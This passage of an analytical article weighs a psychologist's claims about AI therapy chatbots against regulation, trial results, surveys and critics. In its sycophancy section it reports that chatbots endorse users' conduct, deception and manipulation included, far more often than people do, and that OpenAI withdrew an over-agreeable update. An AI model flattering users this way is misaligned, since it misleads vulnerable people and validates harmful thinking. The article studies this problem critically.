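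Wright does see good uses for chatbots. Someone on the verge of a panic attack at two in the morning can't reach their therapist, but a chatbot could remind them of ways to calm down. A shy teenager could rehearse what to say to potential friends at school, then try it on real people. Wright looks forward to a chatbot that experts help create, researchers test rigorously and, ideally, the FDA regulates. She agreed when the interviewer suggested that a more flexible chatbot is also harder to control.

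### What Wright asked Congress and the FDA to do

In the House testimony, the American Psychological Association asked Congress to consider laws on chatbots that would:

- make developers disclose what data they trained a model on and the limits of its advice;
- require independent checks of health claims and safety measures, particularly for products aimed at vulnerable people such as the young;
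- establish who is accountable when bad advice harms someone;
- make companies keep reminding users that they are talking to an AI.

The testimony also called for a ban on AI posing as a licensed professional, human oversight of clinical decisions, and a federal privacy law with a right to "mental privacy". That right would cover data such as eye movements or brain activity recorded by wearable devices, which could reveal someone's state of mind without their intending it. In the Scientific American interview, Wright also suggested limits on "addictive coding tactics" and a requirement to report how often a chatbot detects suicidal thoughts, along with any known suicide attempts or deaths.

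Wright told the FDA's advisers that regulation should address the gap between a product's stated purpose and how people use it. This would be a big change for products like ChatGPT, which do not currently go through device review. She also asked for stronger evidence before products go on sale and closer monitoring afterwards.

No federal law enacting these proposals appears to have passed by late 2026. In January 2026, the National Academy of Medicine described a patchwork of frequently changing state laws. The panellists at its webinar, including Wright, doubted that the federal government would ever produce rules flexible enough to keep up.

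Two California laws that took effect at the start of 2026 are close to several of Wright's proposals. AB 489 bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI where a user might reasonably think otherwise, and requires their operators to report crisis referrals to the state from 2027. Illinois went further than Wright had asked and banned AI therapy altogether in 2025, according to the online publication Pirate Wires (2025).

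The FDA has started work on rules, but they may not be the ones Wright wanted. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reported in August that the agency had published a discussion paper on the subject. According to *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026), a post by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Wright had asked for more evidence at both stages.

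### Do companies make chatbots flatter people on purpose?

There is good evidence that chatbots agree with people too readily. In 2025 a team led by Myra Cheng at Stanford University compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from humans. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In the team's experiments, participants rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the flattering model again. In a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, still described chatbots as tending to flatter users and reinforce their views.

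"Unconditionally" is too strong, though. According to the National Academy of Medicine, ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly when someone discloses distress and share reliable resources, which a chatbot that validated everything wouldn't do. Cheng's team also looked mainly at everyday advice and personal conflicts, so their figure doesn't measure how often chatbots endorse suicidal or delusional thoughts.

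Wright's claim about companies' motives is harder to support. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with, so a model can learn to flatter without anyone planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too agreeable, and partly blamed its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. This partly supports Wright, since OpenAI had tuned its product to please users. But OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw the update if it had intended the flattery.

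The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) similarly says that developers often engineer the underlying models for maximum engagement, and it compares them to the endless feeds of social media. But a similar effect on users doesn't prove that developers had a similar intention. The advisory's practical suggestions don't depend on intention. It asks developers to prompt users to take breaks, limit how much a chatbot remembers and make it seem less human.

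For regulators, it matters more whether companies can fix the problem. GAO reports that there is no universal way to turn off sycophancy, but companies can reduce it by adjusting a chatbot's standing instructions and the reward signals used to train it. Users can only change their settings or word their prompts differently. A company that knows its chatbot flatters vulnerable people, and can reduce the flattery, is responsible for doing so whatever it intended.

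### Privacy and the people most at risk

Wright told Scientific American that chatbots have "absolutely no legal obligation" to protect what people tell them. This overstates the case, because consumer law can hold a company to its own privacy policy and some states protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. She is still right to contrast chatbots with therapists, since ordinary chatbot conversations don't come with a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned people in July 2025 against using ChatGPT as a therapist, citing privacy concerns.

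Young people are plausibly at greater risk, but the available figures measure use and trust, not harm. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO. The American Psychological Association cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. Wright showed the FDA's advisers less alarming figures on why teenagers use companions. The most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), while 12% said they could share things they wouldn't tell friends or family.

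Wright's slides also included a survey of users by Rousmaniere and colleagues that partly counts against her argument. In it, 63.4% of users said talking to a chatbot had improved their mental health, and 9.0% reported harmful responses. Both figures depend on users' judgement. Someone whose chatbot has endorsed their delusion probably won't describe the response as harmful, so the 9.0% could easily be too low.

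Better figures may take a while. John Torous, a digital psychiatry specialist who spoke alongside Wright at the National Academy of Medicine webinar, said researchers had neither a list of the harms chatbots cause nor methods for measuring them.

### Does a validated chatbot exist yet?

At the same webinar, Wright said there would probably be a clinically validated chatbot one day, but that none existed yet. If "validated" means authorised by the FDA, that was still true in November 2026, when GAO reported that the agency had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. But if doing well in a clinical trial is enough, one already existed when she spoke.

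That chatbot is Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth College, which Wright had praised five months earlier. It was the first mental health chatbot based on generative AI to have its trial results published, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). More than 70 specialists helped refine it over 100,000 hours of work, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*.

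The trial, by Michael Heinz and colleagues, had 210 participants, according to another review, *The Digital Mirror*. They were adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to Cheng En Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. All three kinds of symptoms improved more with Therabot. Depression scores fell by about 6.1 points on a 27-point questionnaire, compared with 2.6 points on the waiting list, and the advantage remained at eight weeks.

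This is a large effect, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so the comparison can't separate the effects of Therabot's therapy from those of attention or of expecting to feel better. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot would be safe without supervision.

Other trials of therapy chatbots have had weaker results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies on depression and found a moderate benefit (an average difference of 0.40 standard deviations). Its eight studies on anxiety showed almost no effect. That slightly weakens Wright's example of the panic attack, though calming one attack is different from lowering anxiety over several weeks.

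A small trial that compared a purpose-built chatbot with ChatGPT is a bigger problem for Wright's argument. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) studied 147 adults for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards fixing a problem. A second group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third used neither. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the third group, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression measure, anxiety or wellbeing, and ChatMind didn't significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

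The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between ChatGPT and ChatMind. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so it provides little evidence about the people Wright worries about most. It does suggest that ChatGPT can help some mildly distressed people in the short term, which Wright tends to leave out when she warns about it. In the ChatGPT group, 62% finished all their sessions, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, which fits her point that people find general chatbots more engaging.

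A study by the company Limbic adds support for purpose-built chatbots. According to Innolitics, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a language model on its own, or the same model inside Limbic's software, which screens for risk and guides the conversation. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. On a scale for judging human therapists, Limbic's version scored 4.5, higher than both the language models on their own (3.2) and the human therapists. But high ratings for one session don't show that patients get better.

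By late August 2026 Limbic was treating Medicare patients with depression over the phone. An FDA pilot scheme allows some products to be used while evidence about them is collected, before the agency authorises them, and Limbic's service is part of it. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, and the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis. This is close to what Wright has been asking for. It is also close to the views of the FDA's advisers, who were reluctant to recommend therapy software for high-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Wright's statement that validated chatbots don't exist is still accurate about FDA authorisation, but too sweeping about the research.

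### What psychologists see in their patients

In April 2026 the APA asked psychologists about their patients' use of chatbots. *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (epocrates, 2026) reports that 1,242 of the more than 19,700 psychologists invited responded, or 6.3%. (The APA's press release says it invited more than 22,000, which doesn't fit that rate.) Of the respondents, 77% had patients who were using AI, according to Scientific American.

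The APA asked further questions of psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. Its *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 68% of this group had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, 36% saw some dependency and 15% saw distorted thinking or delusions. The 41% is better evidence of a benefit than the 68%, because a sycophantic chatbot would also make people feel validated.

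These are percentages of psychologists, not patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each have ten patients who talk to chatbots, and 36 of the psychologists each have one patient who has become dependent. The survey figure would be 36%, but 36 of the 1,000 patients, or 3.6%, would be dependent. If those 36 psychologists each had five dependent patients, the survey figure would still be 36%, but 18% of the patients would be dependent.

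There are other reasons not to treat the survey as a measure of harm. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited answered, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to. Respondents only know what their patients tell them, and they don't see the people who use a chatbot instead of a therapist. They also can't easily tell whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusion or the patient was already becoming unwell and started using it more. The survey shows that psychologists are coming across these problems, but not how common they are among users.

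### Two objections to Wright's argument

Pirate Wires quoted Wright's comments on sycophancy in September 2025 and called arguments like hers misleading. It said "AI therapist" can mean ChatGPT or a product built for mental health, such as Sonia, and that ChatGPT is far more likely to just agree with people. It criticised the Illinois ban for covering both.

This criticism of Wright is mostly unfair. She told Scientific American in the same interview that "not all chatbots are the same", and separated those developed for emotional support from general ones like ChatGPT. She later put the two kinds in separate categories in her FDA slides. Her proposals would also allow a tested therapy chatbot, which a ban like the one in Illinois would not. But she sometimes generalizes about chatbots, as when she told the National Academy of Medicine audience that they unconditionally validate what people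 are already doing. Pirate Wires also questioned whether therapy is good for people. Wright assumes it is when she compares real chatbots with a therapist who knows when to challenge a patient, but not every therapist does.

The other objection is that psychologists have a professional interest in warning people off chatbots, which are cheaper and always available. Wright's statements don't suggest that she simply wants to protect psychologists' jobs. She admits that there aren't enough clinicians, says technology has to help, and has praised a chatbot that delivers treatment. Her professional interest is more relevant to the testimony's position that AI should "augment, not replace" clinicians. Safety is a good reason for that position when patients are suicidal or psychotic. The case is weaker for someone with mild depression who can't get an appointment, and trials would need to test whether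 a supervising clinician makes a difference.

The APA also has growing ties to the companies that make chatbots. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced joint work on resources for parents, clinicians and school psychologists. A notice on the APA's *Editorial Fellow* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of the APA's Center for Behavioral Science and AI. These ties give the APA a reason to go easier on the companies, whereas the objection assumes a bias against them.
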